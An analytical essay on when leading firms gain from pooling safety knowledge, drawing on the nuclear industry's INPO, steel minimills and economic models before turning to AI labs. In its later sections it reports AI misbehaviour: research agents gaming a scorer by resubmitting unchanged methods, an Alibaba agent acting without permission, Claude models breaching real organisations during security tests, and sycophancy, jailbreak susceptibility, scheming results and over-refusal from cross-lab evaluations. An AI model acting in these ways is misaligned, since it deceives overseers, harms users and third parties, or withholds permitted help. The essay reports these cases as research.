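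The opening of electricity markets tested this explanation. If utilities had shared knowledge because they were monopolies, competition should have made them less willing to share it. By the late 1990s, 18 states had acted to let customers choose their supplier, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Investor-owned utilities announced 24 mergers or acquisitions in 1996 and 1997, and over 18 months 23 utilities reported that they had sold or meant to sell a total of 81,300 megawatts of generating capacity. A way to shorten outages now had commercial value, and a utility could even profit from a rival's shutdown, since a supply shortage tends to raise the wholesale price for everyone still generating.

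INPO's programmes nevertheless continued. In 2003 they still included peer participation, staff exchanges and reports on operating experience, according to slides for the QMIHS Conference (2003). Reliabilityweb describes a case from 2006, when Entergy's River Bend plant in Louisiana was having trouble controlling the nuclear reaction and had to reduce power or shut down to deal with problems that threatened the fuel. One of its operators telephoned Ed McVey, an Exelon manager he had met on an industry committee. With his superiors' backing, McVey spent a week at River Bend, and the plant successfully applied his suggestions over the following year.

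Exelon and Entergy were probably not selling to the same customers around River Bend, which was far from Exelon's plants in Illinois and the Mid-Atlantic states, although Reliabilityweb calls them competitors. One week of help also can't show what happened to sharing in general. That would require comparing how many events utilities reported to INPO, and how candidly, before and after their markets opened, ideally with utilities that kept their monopolies as a control group. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. E&E News reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant still belonged to INPO in April 2026, but a company can remain a member for insurance reasons while sharing less with the others than it used to.

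The nuclear industry is also a weak test of how competition affects the pooling of safety knowledge. All plants produce the same electricity, and a nuclear plant can usually sell all it generates, so a utility that learns from a rival will seldom take business from that rival. AI labs have more to lose by sharing because their customers choose between visibly different products.

Reactor start-ups have put more strain on INPO than the restructured utilities did. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, told E&E News it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said newcomers had not seen INPO improve their own efficiency and were more likely to regard it as red tape. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor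 company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

Many of these companies have only designs on paper, so they have little operating experience to share and may join later. An accident that turned the public against nuclear power would probably hurt them at least as much as it would hurt an established utility, but that risk has not led most of them to join early.

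### Duke Power had something to learn

Duke looks at first like a strong operator that gave more than it received. Duke's William Lee went to Three Mile Island to lead the recovery effort, and by September 1979 he was chairman of INPO's steering committee, according to a letter sent to the NRC. He was INPO's first chairman until 1982 and later president of WANO. *William S. Lee*, a memorial tribute by Bowman and Holmes (2010), says Duke was known for excellence in designing, building and operating its own plants. UNC Charlotte's *Biography of William States Lee III* ranks Duke's nuclear units among the most efficient in the world.

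Both accounts are tributes to Lee, and neither gives figures on how reliably Duke's reactors ran. Duke could have been excellent at engineering and construction and still had plenty to learn about running a reactor without interruptions. The Oconee reactors also came from Babcock & Wilcox, like those at Three Mile Island, so the accident's lessons applied to them more directly than to most other reactors.

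Duke also had more at stake than most utilities. Between 1967 and 1986 it spent more than $6 billion on its Oconee, McGuire and Catawba plants, according to *Flipping the switch at Duke Power*, and ended up with the second-largest nuclear fleet in the country. Only the three Oconee reactors were running when INPO began. The other four were still under construction, so licensing delays threatened Duke however well it ran its plants. Duke therefore had reason to organise the industry even if its own plants were no better than average.

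Not all of INPO's other early directors came from model utilities. One managed nuclear operations at Boston Edison, whose Pilgrim plant was the subject of a 1987 magazine article entitled "New Blood, Persistent Problems". Companies like Boston Edison had good reason to take part both for protection from other companies' accidents and for help with their own plants. The record of INPO's founding doesn't show which reason mattered more.

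## When does a leader gain from pooling what it knows?

A leader gains from joining a pool if what it learns, plus the protection it gets from having safer rivals, is worth more than the business it loses by helping them. The firm that knows most always has the fewest items to learn, but those few may be worth more to it than a longer list would be to a weaker firm. Even a leader that learns nothing may gain from joining if a rival's accident would hurt it badly enough.

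### Counting what each firm learns

In a hypothetical industry with 100 hazards and three firms, firm A knows how to prevent 80 hazards, B 50 and C 30. If their knowledge is nested, A already knows everything that B and C know, so the pool covers only A's 80 hazards and A learns nothing from it.

Now suppose their knowledge is partly complementary. B can prevent 10 hazards that A can't, and C can prevent 5 that neither of the others can. Each firm still starts with the same number of remedies, but the pool grows to 95.

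| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before joining | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Learned if knowledge is nested (pool of 80) | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Learned if it is partly complementary (pool of 95) | 15 | 45 | 65 |

The same subtraction works for any number of firms:

items a firm learns = items in the pool − items it already knew

After pooling, every firm knows the same items, so the firm that knew the most at the start learns the fewest new ones, however much their knowledge overlaps. The difference between two firms' gains equals the difference in what they knew beforehand. C learns 50 more items than A in both cases because A started with 50 more. We should therefore expect larger gains at the weak nuclear plants whether or not the strong operators had anything to learn.

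This rule assumes that each firm contributes everything it knows and can use everything it receives. Weak firms may fail to use what they receive, like the nuclear plants that did not act on earlier warnings. If C applied only a fifth of its 65 new remedies, it would gain 13, two fewer than A.

A firm can also be wrong about how much it has left to learn. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel firms, most of them minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Ten of the firms, the four largest minimill firms and six others chosen at random, said they routinely traded technical know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up its equipment. The eleventh, Quanex, was included because other firms had named it as an exception. It refused to trade, partly because it felt it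 had nothing to learn.

Some other interviewees disputed Quanex's claim to need nothing, and von Hippel rated its own development work as minor. Nucor and Chaparral, the two firms in the sample with major development programmes, both traded know-how. Two firms are not much evidence, though, and von Hippel could not check what managers told him about their trading. Quanex also made specialty steels and did not regard the minimills as competitors.

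### When fewer items are worth more

A gets 15 new remedies from pooling and C gets 65, so A gains more than C only if each new remedy is worth more than about 4.33 (65 ÷ 15) times as much to A as to C. To gain more than B, A needs each to be worth more than 3 times as much to it as to B.

The ratio A needs depends heavily on how much B and C know that A doesn't. If B and C could prevent all 20 hazards that A cannot, A would need only 3.5 times C's value per item. If they could prevent just one of them, A would need 51 times C's value. If A already knew everything B and C know, no ratio would be high enough.

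A remedy might be worth several times as much to a leader as to a smaller competitor because the leader has more business to protect. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing firms that choose how much to invest in computer security and how much to tell each other about their breaches. In the model, larger firms invest and share more because the return on better security rises with sales. If a remedy's value is proportional to sales and A sells five times as much as C, A's 15 items are worth more to A than C's 65 are to C.

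The items the leader gains may also deserve a lower value. Von Hippel argues that any competent firm can work out most industrial know-how for itself, given time and money. In one of his cases, an aerospace engineer couldn't make a composite part precisely enough and telephoned a colleague at a rival firm that had solved the problem. The engineer's firm was already making the part, with a lot of scrap, and could have found the solution itself. Being told saves a firm at most the time and money it would have spent finding out, and a leader with a large research staff can often find out with little of either. But the 15 remedies that A lacks may be the ones it would find hardest to discover, since it has already found 80 others.

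### The participation condition

What a leader learns is only part of its decision. Its participation condition, which requires that joining leave it better off than staying out, is:

value of items learned + harm avoided through safer rivals − competitive loss > 0

The harm a leader avoids in an average year equals its loss from a rival's accident multiplied by how much pooling reduces the yearly probability of such an accident. Pooling also costs the leader dues and staff time, but for a large firm these are probably small compared with any loss of business.

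A leader can gain from pooling even if it learns nothing, because pooling can make a rival's accident less likely. For example, such an accident might cost the leader $10 billion, and pooling might reduce the yearly probability of one by two percentage points, say from 5 per cent to 3. The leader would then avoid an average loss of $200 million a year. If helping its rivals cost it $150 million a year in lost business, it would come out $50 million ahead. If the cost were $300 million, it would lose $100 million a year by joining. To gain from joining, it would then need to learn things worth more than $100 million a year, or the pool would have to reduce the probability by more than three points.

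These figures are invented, and a real firm would struggle to estimate them. An accident with a yearly probability of 5 per cent happens about once in 20 years, so no firm could tell from a few years without one whether the pool had reduced the risk. But it might notice lost customers within months. A leader that trusts only what it can measure will therefore tend to undervalue the pool's protection.

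The calculation should count only the reduction in risk that results from the leader's own membership. If its rivals could achieve one of the two points by pooling without it, joining would bring the leader only $100 million a year in protection, less than even the lower cost.

### What sharing costs a leader

In von Hippel's model, the competitive loss from sharing know-how depends on what a firm gets in return. He divides the profit from a piece of know-how into two parts. *R* is what a firm earns from using it once its trading partner has it too, and Δ*R* is the extra the firm earns while the partner doesn't. If two firms each have one item that the other lacks, each earns *R* + Δ*R* by keeping its item secret and 2*R* by swapping. Both gain from swapping if *R* is greater than Δ*R*. Either would earn even more by taking the other's item and giving nothing, but it could then expect no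 more help.

The partners in that example are equal, but a leader's partners usually are not. In the partly complementary case, an exchange between A and B gives A 10 items and B 40. If every item has the same *R* and Δ*R*, A's profit changes by 10*R* − 40Δ*R*, so A gains only if *R* is more than four times Δ*R*. B gains as long as *R* is more than a quarter of Δ*R*. If A already knows everything B knows, A gets nothing back and loses whenever exclusive knowledge has any commercial value.

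The minimill managers behaved much as this reasoning implies. A manager at Bayou Steel said, "How much is exchanged depends on what the other guy knows", and added that trade had to be reciprocal. Von Hippel also cites a study of laser research in which nearly every laboratory preferred to give information only to those with something to return. Requiring reciprocity stops firms from taking without giving, but it also excludes the weakest firms, which have the least to offer. A leader that shared only on those terms would trade with its near-equals and leave the most dangerous operators without help.

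Exclusive know-how can be very valuable. One minimill firm made an extra $140 a ton for several years because only it could roll a particular steel shape. (Making a ton of wire rod, a typical minimill product, cost about $284 in 1981.) The firm seems to have lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

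The value of secrecy also changes over time. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally shared most know-how with rivals, but stopped when an important government contract was coming up and resumed after the award. Rivals could have worked out the same things on their own, but not before the contract deadline. A leader in a race might likewise share old lessons freely and withhold those from its newest product, which other firms are likely to need most.

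A firm may lose less by sharing safety knowledge than by sharing production know-how. Von Hippel suggests that rivals can benefit from telling one another about safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin in the chemical industry, though he offers no data on that example. He also found that electric and gas utilities in different regions seemed to share extensively, which is consistent with nuclear utilities losing little by sharing. How much a firm loses by sharing a remedy for a software or AI hazard depends on whether the remedy also makes a rival's product more attractive to customers.

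Gal-Or and Ghose concluded that firms share more about security when their products are close substitutes. In their model, a firm can lose customers by sharing if news of its breaches leaks out, but sharing also makes customers more confident in the other firm. The other firm then raises its price, so the first can charge more as well. This helps firms most when their products are close substitutes, because that is when they compete hardest on price. If sharing instead made customers less willing to buy from the other firm, neither firm would share anything.

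In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, if shared information reduces a rival's cost per unit, the rival can cut its prices, and both firms have less reason to share. The main results assume that the two firms use shared information equally well. In their preliminary study of unequal firms, the more efficient one appeared to have less incentive to share. So although a leader's size gives it more reason to share, its efficiency may weaken that incentive.

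Evidence from factory locations also suggests that strong firms avoid sharing with weaker ones. In *Agglomeration economies, firm heterogeneity, and foreign direct investment in the United States*, Shaver and Flyer (2000) studied industrial clusters, where neighbouring firms pick up one another's skills and technology. They argued that firms with the best technology, staff and suppliers gain little from being in a cluster and suffer when competitors pick up their strengths, while the weakest firms gain a lot and have little to lose. Shaver and Flyer therefore expected adverse selection, in which a voluntary group attracts mainly weaker members. Data on where foreign companies built new American factories, and how long those factories survived, supported this prediction.

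A strong firm would give away less in a safety pool than it does in a cluster. A factory owner can't easily control what neighbours learn, because workers change jobs and suppliers talk. A pool can restrict itself to hazards and remedies, and its members can decide what to submit. The evidence on where firms locate shows that strong firms care about losing their advantages to neighbours, but it probably overstates how much they would lose by joining a well-designed pool.

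### What safer rivals are worth

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modeled two firms that each spend money to prevent breaches and can share some of what they learn. They assumed that a breach at one firm doesn't affect the other's profits, so a firm avoids no harm when its rival becomes safer.

If an outside body could force them to share, both firms would gain. In one numerical example, one firm's security spending falls from 10 to about 7 and the other's from 8 to about 6.3, with roughly the same protection as before. But if each firm can choose how much to share, neither shares anything. A firm that shares helps only its partner, and the partner responds by spending less on its own security, which leaves less for the first firm to learn from. (The proposition as printed has the wrong sign, but the steps of the proof support this conclusion.)

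Firms' behaviour at the time was close to that prediction. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48 per cent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it told an industry information-sharing centre. Firms may have kept quiet for other reasons, such as protecting their reputations, so the survey does not confirm the model.

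Gordon and colleagues propose creating a shared fate by contract. The sharing body would charge each member for the other members' actual losses, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would be expected to suffer if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. A firm could then reduce its bill by making the others safer. If all members behaved as intended, the charges and subsidies would cancel out on average. The Price-Anderson scheme gives reactor owners a weaker incentive of the same kind. Gordon and colleagues' version would be hard to run because the body would have to verify every member's losses and know how sharing affected each firm's risk.

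Where members do benefit from one another's protection, the one with most at stake may provide more than its share. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, imagined two allied countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with a common enemy. Big Atlantis values defence more highly and would buy more of it alone. Once Big Atlantis has bought as much as it wants, Little Atlantis already has more protection than it would have bought for itself, so it buys none. In a more realistic version, where a country becomes less willing to spend on defence the more it has already spent, Little Atlantis may contribute something, but still less than its share.

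Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on the 14 NATO members for which they had 1964 figures. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. There were large exceptions, such as Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy and spent 7.7 per cent. Countries also arm for national purposes, and Olson and Zeckhauser mention that Portugal was using troops against the independence movement in Angola.

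A leader might go on contributing to a knowledge pool even if smaller members gained relatively more, as Olson and Zeckhauser say small allies often do. They also say the comparison between alliances and companies may fail, because a country can only lose when an ally falls to the common enemy, but a company in an industry with few firms is better off when a competitor goes bankrupt.

The harm avoided in the participation condition is smaller if a rival's accident would also bring the leader customers. Suppose the accident still costs the leader $10 billion through stricter regulation and lost public confidence, but also brings it $4 billion of business from the rival's former customers. The net loss is $6 billion, so reducing the accident's probability by two percentage points is worth $120 million a year, which no longer covers a competitive cost of $150 million. If the leader would instead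 gain $12 billion of business, it would profit from the accident, and making its rivals safer would cost it $40 million a year on top of any competitive loss. Gordon and colleagues recognised that a firm in this position has a reason not to share security information, but left that reason out of their model to concentrate on subtler obstacles.

Even a leader with a strong interest in its rivals' safety may not need to join a pool, because it could publish its remedies instead. If rivals applied them just as well, and publishing cost the leader the same $150 million in lost business, it would be $50 million ahead either way, so membership would add nothing. Publishing also spares it inspections and lets it decide what to release. Firms do sometimes give away knowledge for their own benefit. Using a 2003 model, which von Hippel summarises in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*, Harhoff, Henkel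 and von Hippel found that under realistic conditions a firm can profit from revealing its innovations freely, even to competitors. One reason is that manufacturers can then improve the innovation and sell it back to the firm.

A leader gains more from a pool than from publishing if the pool makes rivals act on what they read. Suppose published advice would cut the probability of an accident by only one point, because nobody checks whether other firms follow it, while a pool with INPO-style inspections would cut it by the full two. Publishing would bring the leader $100 million in protection at a cost of $150 million, and joining would bring it $200 million at the same cost. Membership can also cost less than publishing if it keeps the leader's know-how from competitors outside the pool, but that advantage is small if the leader's closest competitors are members too.

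## Do the leading AI labs already know most of what a pool could teach them?

The leading labs probably know most of the remedies a pool could offer. Three of them publish most of the safety research that comes from AI developers, and they can read everyone else's. The leading labs know much less about what has gone wrong inside other companies or who is misusing other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also learned something by testing each other's systems, though apparently more about how to test than about what to fix.

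### Five kinds of safety knowledge

Incident records describe what has gone wrong in testing or in use. Known weaknesses are ways a model can fail, or someone can make it fail, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Test methods are ways of finding weaknesses, from sets of trick questions to long simulated jobs. Remedies include changing how a model is trained and adding software that monitors what it does. Intelligence on misuse covers who tries to use AI for fraud, hacking or other harm, and how.

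Nobody has measured how much of each kind stays private, so the entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Kind of knowledge | Who mostly holds it | How much is public | How fast it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | The lab where the incident happened | What the lab chooses or has to disclose | Slowly, often after an internal investigation |
| Known weaknesses | The model's developer, and outsiders who attack the model | Many that affect all models, fewer that affect one closed model | Quickly once someone publishes an attack |
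| Test methods | Leading labs, universities and government institutes | Many standard tests, fewer of the labs' in-house ones | Quickly if the code is public |
| Remedies | Leading labs and universities | Many papers and some code, but few details of commercial training | Quickly if a developer can copy the method |
| Intelligence on misuse | The company that runs the service | Selected cases | Slowly, though it goes out of date fast |

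A leading lab can often study the weaknesses of a trailing lab's models without that lab's help. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral all release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, this in effect gives outside researchers deep access. DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can therefore examine the internals of a DeepSeek model, while DeepSeek's researchers can test Claude only from the outside. If these companies pooled what they knew about their own models' weaknesses, Anthropic would mainly save itself some of the work of studying the others' models.

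Incidents are different, because they depend on how customers use a system and partly on bad luck. A developer that has published no safety research may still have had an accident worth studying. The Index mentions an incident at Alibaba in which an AI agent acted without permission, and its reviewers thought Alibaba had dealt with it properly. Anthropic could not have worked out what happened there from its own research, though it might have found nothing new in the details if its researchers had already seen agents behave that way.

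Knowledge of misuse is just as scattered, since a company sees mainly what people do on its own service. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, regularly publishes reports on malicious uses it has stopped. A public report can explain a method, but a company that wants to keep the same people off its service needs to recognise them before they change their accounts. The largest services see the most misuse, so their owners would contribute more than they received. But a group that OpenAI has just banned may be new to Google. Developers that release their models' weights would often have little to contribute, because other people run them on their own machines.

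### Three labs publish most of the research

The Index's count of publications is the best recent evidence that knowledge is concentrated. It covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, extended it to May 2026 and added smaller developers.

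| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba | Share of the first three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 93 |
| January–May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 83 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 4 | 90 |

DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai had none of the 127 publications on the list. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had 114 of them and were the top three in every year.

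The count leaves out universities, non-profits and government institutes, which also produce safety research. It gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one. A developer with no entries may still know something about safety, and the Index credits Z.ai with some safety research built into its products.

A bigger difficulty is that the count shows who has the expertise to contribute, but a pool would be especially valuable for what its members have not published. If the labs that publish the most also have the most unpublished knowledge, they would be the main contributors of that too. This seems likely, but nobody outside the labs can check it.

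An earlier survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), gives some idea of what stays private. It sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The figures show what these leading companies were working on, but not how far ahead of everyone else they were, because the survey covered no other companies. Thirty-one papers were about improving the human feedback used in training, 19 about interpretability and 10 about robustness, meaning how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs. Only one was about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result. None were about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or about how to use a model safely if its developer can't trust it.

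Delaney and colleagues warned that labs might be doing research on topics where they publish little. A technique that makes a model safer can also make it more useful, so publishing it may help competitors. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much more helpful. Publication can also help attackers. Delaney and colleagues considered interpretability research fairly harmless to publish, but thought that some work on robustness to attacks was better kept private. The small number of robustness papers may therefore reflect secrecy more than neglect. If so, a confidential pool could teach its members more about robustness than the published record suggests.

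Some of the gaps identified in the 2024 survey have since narrowed without a pool. By 2026, staff from all three labs were mentoring outside researchers through the MATS training programme in work on model organisms and the control of untrusted models. OpenAI had also described the system it uses to monitor its own coding agents.

The leaders also pay for outside research. Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund set up by the British government's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic runs a fellowship. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable grants or mentoring programmes at the other six companies. A leader that wants outside ideas can therefore hire or fund the people who have them, which may suit it better than opening its records to rivals.

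The grades in the Index show a similar gap between the leaders and the rest. Seven outside experts graded the companies on six areas of practice. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta came next with 1.32, and no other company reached 1. Cumming (2025) wrote in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, when the previous edition came out, that the top performers had widened the gap. Meta has since risen from a D to a D+, while xAI and DeepSeek have fallen from a D to an F.

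The grades measure what companies do and disclose, not what they know. They also show that there is much nobody knows. Anthropic and OpenAI each received the highest grade, a D+, for their preparations to control AI systems that match or surpass human abilities. The reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the top three companies. No company had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model would help people cause harm. Such a low top grade is a reason to do more research, but pooling can't provide answers that no lab has.

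### When a lab can find its own remedies

Von Hippel argued that learning a solution from others saves a firm at most the cost of working it out itself. For some AI remedies, that cost may be falling fast. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run agents that do safety research by themselves. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models with public weights. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse).

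For each kind of misbehaviour, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the survey and the others' results, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, according to how much of the remaining gap the method had closed:

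share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a score from 60 to 80 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. The program rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and they could not train the model to copy a stronger one.

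According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. The best methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never been told about, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

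Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The humans had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the human proposals 20 per cent, but the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

Even so, the agents were cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Not counting the processors used for training, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day.

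In one experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with an idea from a human researcher and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. If another expert's idea adds nothing to what the agents find by themselves, a lab with such agents has less reason to join a pool to get ideas. However, these human ideas took at most a day to produce and were untested. A rival lab could offer something more valuable, such as a remedy that had already worked on a large commercial model, or a list of remedies that had failed.

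The agents still relied on other people's knowledge. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on a technique published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. When they stopped the five agents from reading one another's results, it fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Each comparison rests on a single run, so the differences may be partly chance. But they suggest that the agents themselves benefited from pooling, although they didn't need private knowledge from another company.

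A leading lab would want to use this method on its most advanced models, and an early trial at Anthropic suggests that it could. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet been through most of its safety training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one closed 65 per cent of the gap. The version Anthropic released after full training closed 72 per cent. Anthropic says the winning method was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That figure overstates the method's advantage, because the trial measured only the ten kinds of misbehaviour that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct, while the normal procedure has to deal with many others.

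A more basic limit is that the agents work by improving a score, so they can't begin until somebody has noticed a problem and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues say that new or rare failures often have no benchmark. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later added "well-characterized" to the title and removed "reliably", which brought it closer to what they tested. A lab with good automated researchers would therefore have less use for other labs' remedies than for news of problems it hasn't seen. An incident record might be worth more to it than a library of training methods, because its agents could start work as soon as someone had turned the incident into a test.

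Automated research may also create errors that a lab can't find on its own. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much safety research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors spot, leaving the lab confident in an unsafe model. The ten problems that Chen and colleagues chose are easier to check, because benchmarks measure whether a remedy works. Yet a monitor still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Another lab, with different staff and models, might notice mistakes the first one missed. For a leader that automates its research, this outside checking may be a better reason to cooperate than any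 remedy it would receive.

Automation could also help the laggards catch up. Anthropic has released the software behind the study, and the code for two other projects is public too. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents a program designed to correct safety failures with little human help. A developer that has published no safety research can download all three. It would still need to want safer models and to pay for a capable model to run the software, but it would no longer need a leader to teach it each remedy.

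### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned from each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each turned off some of its models' usual external filters so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published the results on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An automated auditor, a version of Claude without the usual refusals, did most of the work. It played a user and invented a situation around the model, starting from one of 250 prompts. The scores for cooperation with misuse are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.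 Claude Opus 4 did the scoring, in nearly all cases blind to which model it was judging.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs, often after only a direct request. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic. In the worst cases, which were most common with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, a model at first questioned a user's apparent delusions but later encouraged them. But o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4 per cent of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

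OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models against the same four of its own. The Claude models were very good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions without web access, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time and were often wrong when they did answer. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made up more answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. Claude Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before acting, although OpenAI had generally found that reasoning improved results.

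Neither company treated the results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better than the other's, and some of OpenAI's prompts came from earlier attacks on OpenAI's models, so those prompts might be less effective against Claude.

The exercise is modest but encouraging evidence that the leading labs have things to learn. OpenAI said that the faults Anthropic found were generally ones it was already working on, and that the good results for reasoning models matched its own. It learned more from the unfamiliar scenarios, including tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. It also re-examined some of its own tests. In one jailbreaking test, the Claude models were about as resistant as o3 once OpenAI had allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. Bowman and colleagues said that Anthropic had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, and had improved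 its tools by testing OpenAI's models. Companies have a reason to say they already knew about their faults, so these accounts may understate what each one learned.

The exercise does suggest that the two labs' test methods were complementary, since each had thought of situations the other hadn't tried, even though both had large safety teams. Bowman and colleagues give a plausible reason: a simulated job can vary in so many ways that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone". They also say that much of the work on such tests is published late or not at all, which leaves blind spots. Two labs could keep learning from each other's tests for a long time, even if their remedies became almost identical.

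However, the two leaders did this without a pool. Each chose a near-equal as its partner, much as the steel firms in von Hippel's study did. A laggard with few tests of its own would have had little to offer in return. Cooperation on safety can evidently also survive some rivalry, since the two labs were in a commercial quarrel at the time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in August because OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

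The results also became outdated quickly. By the time they appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic and harder to misuse. One lab's findings about another lab's model may be useful for only a few months, while a new test method can be used on every later model.

### A test that reached real organisations

A lab with the best safety record in the industry can still be surprised by its own models. Anthropic had the most publications in the Index and the highest overall grade. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that three of its models had breached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, which went back as far as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Similarly, the owner of Three Mile Island had one of the best records in its industry before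 the accident.

Other labs that ran security tests between April and July could have used an early warning. A short notice that a test had reached real systems, with advice on which settings to check, might have been enough for them to inspect their own test setups, even if they knew little about Anthropic's models. INPO's early notices did much the same for the leaking valves at nuclear plants. A notice about running tests safely would also give away little of commercial value, because it wouldn't explain how to build a better model.

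Whether a pool would have helped depends on when Anthropic discovered the breaches. If it learned of them only shortly before disclosing them, it had nothing to share in May or June. If it knew earlier, it may have had good reasons to wait, such as needing to warn the affected organisations and investigate. The other labs might also have decided that their own tests were safe, just as some utilities did not fully act on INPO's advice.

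Labs that hire the same outside firm to test their models may also get warnings through that firm. If the firm finds a fault in the set-up it uses for one client, it can check the other clients' tests for the same fault, but it may need the first client's permission to tell them why. Members of a pool could give that permission in advance by agreeing that their contractors may pass on certain safety warnings without naming the lab concerned.

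### When the lead changes hands

A leading lab may not lead for long. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 17 changes at the top of its AI capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A lab that can't count on staying in front might join a pool as insurance, giving more than it gets while it leads and receiving help once others overtake it.

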